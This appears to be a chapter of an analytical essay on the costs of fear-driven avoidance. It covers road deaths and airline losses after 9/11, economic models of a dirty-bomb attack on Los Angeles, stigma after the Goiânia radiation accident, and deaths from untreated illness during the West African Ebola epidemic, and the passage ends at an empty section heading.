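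Avoiding a dread risk does not always lead to more deaths. After bombs on commuter trains killed about 200 people in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months. López-Rousseau (2005), in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, found no corresponding rise in road deaths, and road traffic fell. Gigerenzer suggests that Spain has less of a car culture, that its public transport recovered quickly, and that decades of terrorism had made Spaniards less fearful of a single attack. The first explanation fits the American finding about highways, but evidence from one country is not enough to tell which of the three mattered.

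### Fear or airport queues?

Some travellers may have avoided airports because of the queues. After the attacks, airlines told passengers to arrive up to two hours before domestic flights, and staff searched some of them again at the gate. *An assessment of the impacts of inspection time on the airline industry's market share after 9/11* reports a simulation of selected routes in which airlines had 32% of the market when inspections took about two hours and 49% when they took ten minutes.

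Blalock and colleagues measured the effect of screening all checked bags. Airports introduced the screening at different times, mostly during 2002, so the economists could compare airports that had started with those that had not. They also compared passengers starting their journey at an airport with passengers changing planes there, who did not have to go through screening again.

Screening reduced the number of passengers starting their journeys by about 6%, and by 9% at the 50 busiest airports. On trips under 500 miles from those airports, where driving is a realistic alternative, the fall was about 16%. The number of connecting passengers did not change, although it should also have fallen if fear of flying had caused the decline.

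To turn this into deaths, Blalock and colleagues used their earlier finding that road deaths rise by 15 for every million fewer passenger boardings. They estimated that screening prevented 3.2 million trips in the last quarter of 2002, with an average of 2.7 boardings each:

3.2 million × 2.7 × 15 per million = about 129 deaths

Passenger counts in Gordon (2005), *The Economic Impacts of a Terrorist Attack on the U.S. Commercial Aviation System*, show about 34.5 million fewer boardings in the last quarter of 2001 than a year earlier. At the same rate, this fall implies roughly 520 road deaths, four times as many as for the later fall. But the earlier fall had several causes, including fear, a recession and the first security delays.

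*Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (2013) includes an estimate that airport delays cause 500 or more road deaths a year. The figure appears to be 129 multiplied by four. If so, it goes beyond the evidence, because Blalock and colleagues could not measure the effect after early 2003 and expected it to shrink as airports improved their screening.

### The economic loss from avoided flights

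Gordon examined what it would cost if terrorists shot down an airliner with a shoulder-fired missile, assuming that the whole US air system would close for a week and that passengers would then return as slowly as they had after September 2001. To measure that recovery, Gordon fitted a trend to earlier passenger numbers and treated the gap between the trend and the actual numbers over 24 months as the loss.

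Each missing domestic trip counts as $1,231 of lost spending on things such as tickets, hotels, meals and shopping. For the rest of the first year after the shutdown, 48 million missing trips at $1,231 each come to $59 billion. Gordon added international trips, subtracted an allowance for extra phone calls and teleconferences, and fed the results into an input-output model, which traces how a fall in one industry's sales reduces its suppliers' sales. The total over two years was $249 billion to $394 billion, up to 95% of it after the shutdown. Gordon and three colleagues published a revised version in 2007, with an upper figure of $420 billion, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Terror Attack Could Cost U.S. Commercial Aviation $420B* (2007).

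*The Economic Impacts of the September 11 Terrorist Attacks* (Rose and colleagues, 2009) estimates the losses from the actual attack on the World Trade Center. Its figure for air travel and tourism is much lower, at around $100 billion. *Assessment of the Regional Economic Impacts of Catastrophic Events* (Giesecke, Burns and colleagues, 2010) compares the two estimates, then models fear after a future attack. Three differences account for much of the gap between the estimates.

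First, they measured different things. Gordon's figure is gross output, which counts every sale, including sales from one firm to another. If an airline sells a $300 ticket and buys $100 of fuel from an American refinery to fly the passenger, gross output is $400, but gross domestic product (GDP) rises by only $300. Giesecke and colleagues convert the published estimate of nearly $400 billion into about $240 billion of GDP, the measure that Rose and colleagues used.

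The baselines also differ, because Rose and colleagues allowed for a recession that was already reducing air travel before the attacks, while Gordon assumed continued growth. From October 2001 to August 2002, there were about 64 million fewer domestic boardings than a year earlier, or 32 million round trips. Most of the difference between that figure and Gordon's 48 million is predicted growth that might not have happened even without the attacks.

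Finally, an input-output model assumes that people and firms can adjust only a little, but a family that cancels a flight may spend the money on a new kitchen. Rose and colleagues used a computable general equilibrium model, in which prices change and buyers switch to other purchases, so a fall in one industry does less damage to the whole economy.

The lower estimate is a more credible measure of the attacks' cost, but it also depends on how much of the decline the recession caused. *Total Economic Consequences of Terrorist Attacks* (Rose and Blomberg, 2011) includes one study whose estimates range from zero to $549 billion, depending on whether the decline is attributed to the recession or the attacks.

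They break down Rose and colleagues' estimate as follows:

| Loss of GDP | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced air travel and tourism | $50 billion | $60 billion | $110 billion |
| Other business interruption | $12 billion | $14 billion | $26 billion |

Avoidance accounts for 81% of the $136 billion in this table. The exact share is uncertain because Rose and Blomberg also give the total as $109 billion and do not explain the discrepancy. Either way, avoidance cost far more than the ordinary interruption of business, and more than the $22.7 billion of property damage in and around the World Trade Center. The direct loss from interruption would have been $43 billion instead of $12 billion if 95% of the area's businesses had not found new premises fairly quickly.

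Baggage screening contributed to the air-travel loss, which Rose and Blomberg attribute entirely to fear. Blalock and colleagues estimate that screening alone cost airlines about $1.1 billion in the last quarter of 2002. The industry estimated its own losses from the attacks at about $10.1 billion in the last quarter of 2001.

### Fear and anger lead to different policies

News can make people angry as well as afraid. In late 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues tested the effects of both emotions on a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, and they published the results in 2003 as *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*. To induce fear, they showed some participants real news material about anthrax sent through the mail. To induce anger, they showed others a real news report of people abroad celebrating the attacks. Participants also wrote about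 what made them afraid or angry.

The fear group then gave higher estimates of the risk of terrorism and planned more precautions than the anger group. The fear group was also more likely to support building ties with Muslim countries, while the anger group was more likely to support deporting foreigners without valid visas. People who had felt more fear or anger before the experiment showed similar patterns in their estimates of risk. Women saw more risk than men, and differences in emotion explained 60% to 80% of that gap.

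Random assignment makes this much better evidence than a correlation between coverage and opinion. But the two reports differed in content as well as in emotion. A story about foreigners celebrating could increase support for deportation even among people who felt no anger. Participants also gave their opinions right after the news material, so the experiment cannot show how long the effects lasted.

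### How long support for counter-terrorism lasted

Support for protection against terrorism lasted much longer than the change in driving. In Pew Research Center's January surveys, 83% of Americans called defending the country against terrorism a top priority in 2002. The figure was still 69% in 2012 and rose to 76% in 2015. People can call something a priority without giving anything up, so questions about spending are a better test. When Pew asked about anti-terrorism spending in early 2013, about a third of Americans wanted to increase it and only about a fifth wanted to cut it. Most of the rest would have kept it the same.

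These surveys show that people can want protection long after they have returned to their normal habits. Later attacks, such as those in London in 2005, probably helped keep support high, so the surveys don't show how long one event would have sustained it. Travellers could also value security while resenting it. Blalock and colleagues cite a 2003 poll in which 63% said airport security was becoming "more of a hassle", and other surveys in which passengers accepted some inconvenience to feel safer.

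### Was the spending worth it?

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart argue in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) that the United States spent far too much. By their count, the extra spending on domestic security came to more than $1 trillion over the decade after the attacks. They asked how many attacks the country would have to face each year for an extra $75 billion a year to pay for itself. For an attack like the failed car bombing of Times Square in 2010, they assumed a loss of $100 million, and they assumed that the extra spending removed 45% of the risk:

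$75 billion ÷ ($0.1 billion × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year

That is more than four a day, but the answer depends on the size of the attack. If each one cost $200 billion, roughly the scale of September 2001, the same formula gives 0.83 a year, or about eight in a decade. That is still far more than anyone has observed, although no one knows how many attacks would have happened without the spending.

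A stronger reply is that a total for all security spending is of little use in judging any one measure. Mueller and Stewart themselves found that strengthened cockpit doors were good value and that air marshals were not. Gordon concludes that another measure, equipping airliners to deflect missiles, might be justified even if the probability of an attack were as low as 0.3. The equipment would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. At that probability, the expected loss is $75 billion to $118 billion, about the same as the highest cost.

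If the loss is about $110 billion, as Rose and colleagues estimate, the probability would have to be about 0.9 to justify the highest cost and 0.09 to justify the lowest. Both calculations assume that the equipment always works and that one downed plane would frighten people as much as the attacks of September 2001 did. The second assumption is particularly doubtful, since the hijackers killed thousands of people and destroyed the World Trade Center.

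Security measures might also be justified if they reassure people enough to keep them flying. Blalock and colleagues' results do not rule this out, because they compared airports with one another and so could not detect reassurance that passengers felt at all airports at once. But they found that baggage screening discouraged some people from flying, and any estimate of its benefits should subtract the resulting road deaths.

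## A dirty bomb in Los Angeles: an estimate in which fear causes most of the loss

A dirty bomb is a conventional explosive combined with radioactive material. No one has set one off in a city, so estimates of what the resulting fear would cost have to come from models. Giesecke and colleagues modelled an attack on downtown Los Angeles. In their 2010 working paper, they estimated that fear of the district would cost the region about eight times as much as the deaths, injuries and closure. Their estimate in the 2012 journal article that followed was about 15 times as much.

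Nearly all of the working paper's estimated loss from fear depends on one assumption about how far property values in the district would fall.

### The attack and the closure

The scenario comes from the US Department of Homeland Security. The attack kills 180 people and seriously injures 270, and another 20,000 may need decontamination or medical care. Radioactive material covers about 36 city blocks but does little physical damage. The economists placed the attack in the financial district, which produces about 2% of Los Angeles County's GDP, and assumed that officials would close the district for 30 days to clean it up.

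Firms there produce about $16.8 billion of gross output a year, so the closure costs them:

$16.8 billion × 30/365 = $1.4 billion

Casualties add very little to the estimated loss. Giesecke and colleagues count each death as the loss of one year's work, at an average wage of $51,911, and assume that 80% of the victims had jobs. That comes to about $42,000 a death, or $7.5 million for all 180 deaths. Injuries add $18.7 million. This is a reasonable way to measure lost output, but it leaves out almost everything that matters about a death. If an analyst valued each life at $5 million, the deaths would come to $900 million, and the ratio of 8 would fall to about 5.5. The scenario also includes no deaths from the response itself, such as those in the hurried evacuations around Fukushima.

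### What the model does

The economists traced the loss through the rest of the county with a computable general equilibrium model, the kind that Rose and colleagues applied to the attacks of September 2001. It covers 436 industries, along with households, government, and trade with the rest of the country and the world. In the model, each industry minimizes its costs, households spend their income in the way that suits them best, and prices adjust until supply matches demand in every market. The economists then introduce a disruption, for instance by making firms less productive during the closure, and calculate the new prices and quantities. The loss is the difference between the results with and without the disruption.

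In the model, the closure reduces the county's GDP by $1.87 billion. This is more than the original loss of $1.4 billion, mainly because employment falls too. A simple input-output model would typically have doubled the original loss. In this model, wages fall slightly, which lowers costs for other industries, and agriculture and manufacturing grow a little.

The model has a short-run and a long-run version. In the short run, which covers the year of the attack, the county keeps its buildings, machines and nearly all its residents, so a shock mostly changes wages and profits. In the long run, perhaps five to ten years later, investment and people have had time to go elsewhere, so the economy can shrink.

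Giesecke and colleagues represent fear as three changes in the terms on which people will deal with the district.

| Who is afraid | What they want | Loss of GDP in the first year | Loss in a typical later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | A return 20.2% higher than before | $22 million | $2,941 million |
| Customers outside the county | A 25% discount on food, shopping, tourism and hospitality | $6 million | $66 million |
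| Workers | Wages 0.25% higher | $7 million | $41 million |
| Total | | $35 million | $3,049 million |

Fear costs little in the first year because existing offices remain even if investors refuse to pay for new ones. Over time, owners stop replacing worn-out buildings and equipment. Capital becomes scarcer and more expensive, the county's prices rise by about 0.2%, customers buy from elsewhere, and people leave as jobs disappear. In a typical later year, the county has about 0.8% less capital and 0.5% less employment than it would have had.

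People can react this way without panicking. An investor who wants a higher return before buying an office near a recent attack is being cautious, perhaps too cautious.

### Adding up ten years

To get a total, Giesecke and colleagues assume that the annual loss rises evenly from $35 million in the year of the attack to $3,049 million five years later, then falls evenly to zero in the tenth year. The average over an even rise or fall is halfway between its ends, so the sum is short:

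Year of the attack and the next five: 6 × (35 + 3,049)/2 = $9,252 million

Following four years: 4 × 3,049/2 = $6,098 million

Total: $15,350 million

The closure and casualties together cost $1,897 million of GDP, and the $15,350 million total is about 8.1 times that. If future losses count for 5% less with each year of delay, the total falls to $12.1 billion and the ratio to 6.4.

The shape of this rise and fall is illustrative, as the working paper makes clear. The economists used the model to estimate the loss in one typical later year, but they chose when the peak comes and when the fear ends.

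### How a fall in property values becomes a $3 billion loss

Investors' demands cause 96% of the loss in a typical later year. The estimate of their effect starts from research on property near health hazards. House prices fell by 15% after an unexplained outbreak of childhood leukaemia, and commercial property near small hazardous waste sites in cities lost 36% of its value. A study of larger toxic sites found that house prices rose by only 0.7% to 4.7% after a clean-up, and may not have risen at all. Giesecke and colleagues chose 15% because it was a rough midpoint and because the leukaemia outbreak, sudden and of uncertain danger, seemed most like a dirty bomb.

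The clean-up study is hard to interpret. House prices may have risen so little because the sites had never put many buyers off, or because the clean-ups failed to reassure buyers. If the second explanation is right, the small rise would be evidence that stigma lasts.

The economists converted the 15% into a higher return in three steps:

1. They assumed that the district's buildings and equipment were worth 1.25 times what they would cost to replace. A 15% fall in value reduces this ratio by about 0.19.
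2. With a 5% discount rate and 7% depreciation, they multiplied the change by 0.13 to get the equivalent change in annual return, about 2.4 percentage points.
3. The usual return before depreciation is about 12%, so 2.4 points is an increase of about 20%.

A shorter calculation gives a similar answer. If an office earns $12 a year and its price falls from $100 to $85, its yield rises from 12% to 14.1%, an increase of about 18%. Investors who will pay no more than $85 are in effect demanding a 14.1% yield.

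Investors in the model normally get about 5% after depreciation, so an extra 2.4 points raises the return they require by roughly half. The loss peaks five years after officials reopened the area, at 31% of the roughly $9.8 billion of GDP that the district produces each year.

The next table shows how the estimate changes if the shock is smaller or shorter, assuming that the loss from investors' demands is proportional to the fall in property values. In the four-year case, the loss grows at the same pace as before but peaks in the second year after the attack and reaches zero in the fourth. The ratio to the ordinary loss of $1.9 billion is in brackets.

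| Fall in property values | Loss if fear lasts ten years | Loss if fear lasts four years |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | $36 billion (19) | $5.9 billion (3.1) |
| 15% | $15.35 billion (8.1) | $2.5 billion (1.3) |
| 7.5% | $8.0 billion (4.2) | $1.3 billion (0.7) |
| 5% | $5.5 billion (2.9) | $0.9 billion (0.5) |
| None | $0.6 billion (0.3) | $0.1 billion (0.1) |

If the fear lasts four years instead of ten, the loss falls by five-sixths, because it has less time to build up and to continue. Four years of fear would cost more than the closure only if property lost more than about 11% of its value.

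### Why the ratio rose from 8 to 15

For the 2012 article, the researchers also surveyed 625 people across the United States after showing them a mock newspaper article and newscasts about the attack, according to CREATE, a University of Southern California centre that studies the economics of terrorism. Of these, 41% said that after six months they would still not consider shopping or dining in the district. On average, people wanted 25% more pay to go back to a job there.

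Giesecke and colleagues translated the answers into the higher wages and lower prices used in the model. They also drew on earlier research on stigmatized property, so the crucial figure for investors is probably still based on that research.

The survey seems to have changed the estimated cost of fear very little. CREATE gives a total loss of nearly $16 billion and an immediate loss of just over $1 billion, which leaves about $15 billion for fear, almost the same as in the working paper. The ratio rose mainly because the immediate loss fell from $1.9 billion to about $1 billion.

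CREATE does not explain the fall. The economists may have switched from gross output to GDP to measure the closure. Thirty days of the district's GDP is $0.8 billion, and if the loss spreads through the county as it did before, the total is about $1.1 billion. The lower figure would make sense, since a closed office doesn't use most of the supplies and services it would normally buy.

The researchers also can't have used the survey's wage figure unchanged in the model for the whole period, unless they cut the other effects sharply. That figure is 100 times the 0.25% in the working paper. Scaling up the earlier result in proportion would give a loss of about $4 billion from wages alone in a typical later year, more than the working paper's total for all three groups.

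*Public Response* (Burns, 2009), a set of slides by one of the researchers, gives preliminary results from the same project. In these results, required returns and wages rise by 3%, spending falls by 3%, and the indirect effects add 155% to the direct ones. The project's ratio of indirect to direct effects went from about 1.6 to 8 to 15 in three years. The differences come from the researchers' assumptions and methods, not from any event in Los Angeles.

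### Would people and firms behave this way?

Survey respondents give up nothing by saying they would stay away from a place. Most people in a nationwide sample had probably never shopped in the district, and few can have had a job there to lose. An employee would have to weigh the danger against the need to pay rent, and might well go back for much less than 25%.

Comparisons within the survey are more reliable, since people who exaggerate are likely to do so for every scenario. In *RDD Attack on Los Angeles*, Burns reports that participants also read about an earthquake near the city that killed 195 people. In both scenarios, officials declared the area safe after 30 days. Participants were much more reluctant to visit or do business with Los Angeles after the bomb, although it killed slightly fewer people. This is good evidence of dread, but some of the reluctance may be reasonable, because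 terrorists may strike again.

After real attacks, avoidance has faded much faster than the model assumes. In the 2009 slides, the drop in passengers on London's trains after the 2005 bombings halved in about 45 days, and the drop in American air travel after September 2001 halved in about 90. At the slower rate, about 6% of the avoidance would be left after a year. But avoidance after a dirty bomb could last longer, because the trains and planes had no lingering contamination. Passengers can also change their minds quickly, while a developer who cancels an office tower won't necessarily revive the project when the fear passes.

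Firms can also adapt to a 30-day closure. Moving offices might not be worthwhile, since most firms from the World Trade Center area took two to four months to relocate fully after September 2001. But Giesecke and colleagues point out that financial firms can shift work to other branches or let staff work from home. They expect this to substantially reduce the loss from the closure, but to reduce the long-run loss from fear much less. Working elsewhere could even increase the loss to the district if firms find they can manage without a downtown office.

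The loss also depends on where firms go. The model treats the county as a single place, so it can't show the effect of a bank moving from the financial district to an office a few miles away. The district would lose a tenant, but the county would lose almost nothing. *A Radiological Bomb Attack on the Downtown Los Angeles Financial District* models a similar attack and counts only business interruption. If firms shut or leave the region, the loss is $5.9 billion of output and about 40,000 jobs. If they relocate within the region, the affected zones still lose $2.6 billion, but the region as a whole loses nothing. The scenario the paper presents as most realistic is a mixture of the two, and the loss is only slightly below $5.9 billion because the worst-hit zone stays empty for so long.

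The national loss would be smaller still, because investors who avoided Los Angeles would put much of their money into Phoenix or Seattle, and some workers would follow. The $15 billion figure estimates one county's loss, so a federal official who used it as the national cost would exaggerate the benefit of preventing the attack.

How much people fear contamination also affects how long officials should spend on the clean-up. Giesecke and colleagues assume that half of the discounted loss, about $6 billion, comes from fear of leftover contamination. Another month of closure would cost $1.9 billion, so it would be worthwhile only if the extra cleaning removed at least 31% of that fear. If property values fell by 5% instead of 15%, the extra month would have to remove nearly 90%. A longer closure might also convince people that the danger was worse than officials admitted.

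### Goiânia, 1987: avoidance after a real contamination

In September 1987, scavengers in Goiânia, a Brazilian city of about a million people, took apart a radiotherapy machine that a clinic had abandoned. Families passed around the glowing material inside, and nobody who handled it knew it was radioactive. Four people died. According to *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), the International Atomic Energy Agency's official review, 249 people were contaminated, and 20 of them needed hospital treatment.

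The consultant John Petterson visited the city that November and again the following April. His *Goiania Incident Case Study* (1988) found that local newspapers had reported the accident on 28 September, but widespread alarm began only on 1 October, after an exaggerated television broadcast from São Paulo. By late April, 125,800 people had queued for a radiation check. About one in 500 was contaminated, nearly half of them only on their clothes or shoes. The IAEA puts the number screened at about 112,000 and reports that 74% came voluntarily because they feared radiation.

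Of the first 60,000 people in the queues, about 5,000 had rashes, vomiting, diarrhoea or similar symptoms, and none of the 5,000 was contaminated. Most said their symptoms had begun before the news broke. Petterson suspects that many had an ordinary allergy or stomach complaint and blamed it on radiation once they heard about the accident. After the first month or so, such cases almost disappeared.

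Queuing for a check was a sensible response to an invisible danger that had put people in hospital, though Petterson calls the reaction a panic. Some people's treatment of others was much harder to defend. A crowd blocked and stoned the hearse carrying a six-year-old victim to the cemetery, although she lay in a lead-lined coffin. Some doctors and dentists turned away patients who had no certificate showing they were free of contamination.

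This was stigma, a lasting suspicion of a place, its people and its products, whether or not they are dangerous. In *The Reality of Perception*, Petterson (1988) describes how hotels in other cities refused guests from Goiânia, and how bus drivers and pilots refused to carry them. More than 8,000 residents obtained official certificates that they were not contaminated. These didn't always help, because many Brazilians thought they were forgeries or wondered why an uncontaminated person would need one.

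### How long buyers and tourists stayed away

People also avoided goods and places that had nothing to do with the accident. The region's farm products came from outside the city, and nobody ever found contamination in them.

| What people avoided | Initial fall | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Farm products | Wholesale prices down by up to 50% | About 90% of the old price by January 1988, then little change to April |
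| Clothing and other manufactured goods | Prices down by about 40% | Fast, after makers replaced the labels with false ones |
| Hotels in Goiânia | About 40% of rooms empty for six weeks, in a season when hotels were usually almost full | Near normal by April 1988 |
| Hot-springs resort about an hour away | Occupancy down by 30% to 40% | Complete within two months |
| Homes near the contaminated sites | Prices "plummeted" | Considerable, but residents thought prices were still below normal in April |

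The fall in farm prices overstates how much consumers avoided Goiânia's produce. Wholesalers told frightened farmers that nobody would want their produce, bought it for as little as half price, and sold it in other parts of Brazil for nearly the usual amount. When the farmers found out, they agreed to refuse low offers, and prices recovered quickly. Much of the farmers' loss therefore went to the wholesalers as profit, so Brazil as a whole lost less than the farmers did. Local businesses blamed the remaining 10% price gap on rival states, which they said kept reminding buyers of the accident, but Petterson found no documents to prove it. The gap mattered because the profit on many products was only about 10%.

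According to the IAEA, sales of the state's main products fell by a quarter in the period after the accident. Petterson estimates that recorded sales fell by 30% in October and November, a loss of about 1 billion cruzados. The shorter account converts this to $20 million and the longer one to $7 million. The conversions evidently use different exchange rates, about 50 and 140 cruzados to the dollar, and the first is probably closer to the rate when the losses occurred. Losses in unrecorded sales, which Petterson believes were several times larger than recorded sales, would add to either figure.

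The federal government spent about 400 million cruzados on monitoring, clean-up and treatment, and the highest published estimates of the state's costs were above 2 billion. On those figures, recorded sales losses were less than half the cost of the official response. Unrecorded losses in sales and tourism could easily make the total cost of avoidance exceed the cost of the response, but no one measured them well enough to calculate a ratio like the one for Los Angeles.

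Fear also made the official response more expensive. Under political and public pressure, the authorities set their limits for action at roughly a tenth of the lowest levels that international guidelines recommended. The IAEA blames these limits for the large volume of waste, which filled more than 275 lorries. The Los Angeles estimate does not include any clean-up costs.

Petterson had a reason to emphasize the damage. The follow-up study was partly funded by the state of Nevada, where the federal government planned to bury nuclear waste, and one of the study's stated aims was to show that Americans would react similarly. But Petterson also reports contrary evidence, such as the quick return of the tourists, and had expected the effects to be over by March 1988. The IAEA reports that technicians from Brazil's nuclear energy commission found that about 90% of residents had suffered no significant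 decline in their living standards or working circumstances.

The Goiânia accident confirms that stigma can hurt places and products that were never contaminated, and suggests that most customers come back within months. In the Los Angeles model, however, customers account for only about 2% of the loss in a typical later year, and investors account for nearly all of it. Petterson last visited Goiânia seven months after the accident, which was too early to tell whether firms had stopped investing there.

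## Ebola, 2014 to 2016: untreated illness in West Africa and news coverage in the United States

Ebola is a virus that spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are ill with it or have died of it. The largest epidemic so far began in Guinea in December 2013 and spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone. It caused 28,610 reported cases and 11,323 deaths before it ended in June 2016, according to *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026), an analysis by the American health policy organization KFF.

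The danger from Ebola was high in West Africa, where many people with other illnesses went without treatment. It was very low for the public in the United States, where doctors had confirmed only four cases by the end of October 2014. Ebola still dominated American news for weeks, and that December Congress voted $5.4 billion to fight it.

### Why people stopped using clinics

Several health workers died of Ebola early in 2014. Hospitals then had more patients and fewer staff, and many clinics closed. Curfews, closed borders and disrupted transport also made it harder to reach the clinics that stayed open, according to *Effects of Response to 2014–2015 Ebola Outbreak on Deaths from Malaria, HIV/AIDS* (Parpia, Ndeffo-Mbah and colleagues, 2016).

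Patients also stayed away by choice. In United Nations surveys, fear of catching Ebola at the clinic had greatly reduced the number of people seeking care, and in some places outpatient attendance fell to as little as 10% of normal. Malaria and Ebola both cause fever, dizziness and aches, so a parent could reasonably worry that staff would put a child with malaria among Ebola patients.

Some people did not trust the health workers. Rumours spread in Guinea that medical teams were bringing the disease, and in September 2014 villagers in Womey killed eight members of a team that had come to teach them about Ebola. The same problem has returned in the epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026, where officials say that attacks on health teams and misinformation are making the outbreak harder to stop, according to AP's *Ebola death toll in Congo exceeds 6,000 as health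 workers endure attacks* (2026).

### Extra deaths from malaria, HIV and tuberculosis

Parpia and colleagues estimated how many people died because they missed treatment for three common diseases. They modelled the year from March 2014 twice, once with normal care and once with less treatment starting in June 2014, by which time Ebola had reached the main cities. In their main scenario, treatment fell by half.

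The malaria model follows children under five in eight-day steps, each roughly the length of one episode. In each step a child is well, mildly ill, severely ill or dead, and the chance of moving between these states depends on treatment. Families usually buy medicine for mild malaria from a shop, so in the model the epidemic affects treatment only for severe cases.

The midpoints of the model's ranges give an idea of the effect. About 70% of children with severe malaria normally get treatment. About 12.5% of treated children die, and 62.5% of untreated ones. Among 1,000 severely ill children:

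Normal care: 700 × 0.125 + 300 × 0.625 = 275 deaths

Treatment halved: 350 × 0.125 + 650 × 0.625 = 450 deaths

That is a 64% rise. The full model gives increases of 48% to 54%, probably because it includes three months of normal care and some deaths from mild malaria.

These odds also suggest that keeping a severely ill child at home was usually a mistake. *Vaccination hesitancy* cites an early World Health Organization (WHO) estimate that Ebola killed 70% of the people who caught it. At that rate, the child would have been safer at home only if the chance of catching Ebola in hospital was above about 80%. But parents did not know the odds and often could not tell which fevers were severe, so they were not panicking when they avoided hospitals where nurses had died of Ebola.

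For HIV and tuberculosis, the researchers used simpler decision trees, which branch according to whether patients get treatment and whether it works. In these models, halving treatment raised tuberculosis deaths by 51% to 61%, but HIV deaths by only 9% to 16%, since untreated HIV usually kills more slowly.

Across the three countries, the main scenario gives about 6,800 extra deaths from malaria, 2,700 from tuberculosis and 1,100 from HIV. The total depends heavily on how far treatment fell:

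| | Ebola deaths to 8 March 2015 | Extra deaths if treatment fell 10% | If it fell 50% (95% interval) | If it fell 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 2,170 | 1,848 | 6,269 (2,564–12,407) | 11,890 |
| Liberia | 4,162 | 360 | 1,535 (522–2,878) | 2,803 |
| Sierra Leone | 3,629 | 843 | 2,819 (844–4,844) | 5,525 |
| Total | 9,961 | 3,051 | 10,623 | 20,218 |

If treatment fell by half, the extra deaths would slightly outnumber the deaths from Ebola, by 1.07 to 1. Interpolating between the columns puts the break-even point at a fall of about 47%, so the main finding holds only narrowly. Guinea accounts for most of the extra deaths, and a fall of only 15% there would have been enough for them to match the deaths from Ebola. In Liberia, the central estimate of extra deaths stays below the Ebola toll even if treatment fell by 90%.

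Parpia and colleagues report that a separate model, *Malaria morbidity and mortality in Ebola-affected countries caused by decreased health-care capacity* (Walker, White and colleagues, 2015), estimated about 5,200 extra malaria deaths when care fell by half. Using that figure lowers the total for the three diseases to about 9,000, which is close to the original estimate but below the number of Ebola deaths.

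Counting deaths also understates the secondary harm because it doesn't account for years of life lost. Ebola mostly killed young adults, while nearly two-thirds of the modelled extra deaths were of children under five, who would on average have lost more years of life.

### Did treatment really fall by half?

Parpia and colleagues based the 50% on reports of disrupted care, some of which described much larger falls. Clinic records vary widely. Wilhelm and Helleringer (2019), in *Utilization of non-Ebola health care services during Ebola outbreaks*, found 22 studies that compared clinic use before and during the epidemic, with 235 separate estimates of the change. Another review, *Effects of the West Africa Ebola Virus Disease on Health-Care Utilization*, includes these:

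| Service | Place | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| HIV testing | Guinea | 46% |
| New patients starting HIV treatment | Guinea | 47% |
| Preventing HIV transmission from mother to child | Sierra Leone | 23% |
| Fever cases seen at health facilities | Guinea | 15% |
| Children admitted with malaria | One hospital in Sierra Leone | 80% |

The HIV figures from Guinea are close to 50%, but they are for people who had not yet started treatment. Missing a test is less dangerous in the short run than running out of drugs, although the review also mentions studies in which more patients did not renew their prescriptions.

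The figure for fever in Guinea matters most, because malaria in Guinea accounts for 40% of the extra deaths in the main scenario. If treatment for severe malaria there fell by only 15%, the extra malaria deaths would drop from 4,275 to about 1,800, and the three-country total to about 8,100. Using the 80% fall for malaria in Sierra Leone would add back about 1,100 deaths. The 15% figure is for fevers, most of which are not severe malaria, and the 80% figure comes from one hospital, which may not represent the country.

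The model also leaves out much, including women who gave birth without skilled help, children who missed vaccinations, and malaria deaths among older children and adults. It does not account for any faster spread of the three diseases. Secondary deaths therefore probably numbered in the thousands, the same order of magnitude as deaths from Ebola. Calculating excess mortality, as researchers did after Hurricane Maria, would have been a better test, but most deaths in these countries were not registered.

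### The economic cost of avoidance

The World Bank published its first estimates in September 2014, in *The Economic Impact of the 2014 Ebola Epidemic*. Its economists concluded that the cost of treating patients and the loss of their work mattered less than "aversion behavior", their term for avoidance by other people. The Center for Global Development reports, for instance, that the number of visitors to Sierra Leone fell by 75% between April and August 2014, and that business travel fell even more.

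To estimate the loss, the economists revised their growth forecasts industry by industry, using information from the three countries. They soon had to revise them again. These are the forecasts of GDP growth, from World Bank reports and from a December press release that Scoop's *Ebola* reproduces:

| Forecast | Guinea | Liberia | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, before the epidemic | 4.5% | 5.9% | 11.3% |
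| 2014, as of early October | 2.4% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| 2014, as of December | 0.5% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| 2015, as of January 2015 | −0.2% | 3.0% | −2.0% |

World Bank (2015) attributes part of the weak economic outlook for 2015 to investors' reluctance. It also puts the damage to the three governments' budgets in 2014 at more than $500 million, nearly 5% of the countries' combined GDP.

The forecast for the wider region improved even as the forecasts for these countries got worse. The World Economic Forum's *How much economic damage is Ebola causing?* (2014) gives two scenarios from October 2014, in which West Africa would lose either $3.8 billion or $32.6 billion by the end of 2015. The Standard's *World Bank* gives a January estimate for 2015 of at least $1.6 billion for the three countries, and up to $6 billion for Africa if the disease spread. The large regional epidemic assumed in October's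 worst case had not happened, and although the estimates cover different areas and periods, the worst case was clearly much smaller by January.

The share of the loss due to avoidance is uncertain, because output falls in the same way whether traders stay at home or the government closes the market. Export prices also fell during the epidemic, and World Bank (2016) analyses the effects of both the epidemic and the lower prices. Comparing actual growth with forecasts from before the epidemic would attribute some of the damage from lower prices to Ebola.

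### When avoidance saves lives

Some of this avoidance also slowed the epidemic. Suppose each patient infects 1.5 others on average. Starting from 100 patients, five rounds of infection will produce about 2,000 new cases. If people cut their risky contacts by a fifth, each patient infects 1.2 others, and five rounds will produce about 900. The figures are invented, but they show why a modest change in behaviour can prevent many deaths.

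An estimate that counts only lost output treats all avoidance as a cost and omits any benefit from making a milder outcome more likely. The World Bank's October scenarios differ by about $29 billion, so avoidance that cost $1.6 billion would have paid for itself if it had raised the chance of the milder outcome by about six percentage points.

This defence applies to some kinds of avoidance much better than others. People who stopped washing the bodies of relatives, or kept away from crowded wards, avoided a real risk of infection. An investor in London who cancelled a project in Freetown prevented few infections, if any. Avoiding clinics is the hardest case to judge, because it may have prevented some deaths from Ebola while causing others from malaria. Parpia and colleagues estimated only the added deaths, so their total is not the net effect of avoiding clinics.

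### A thousand television reports

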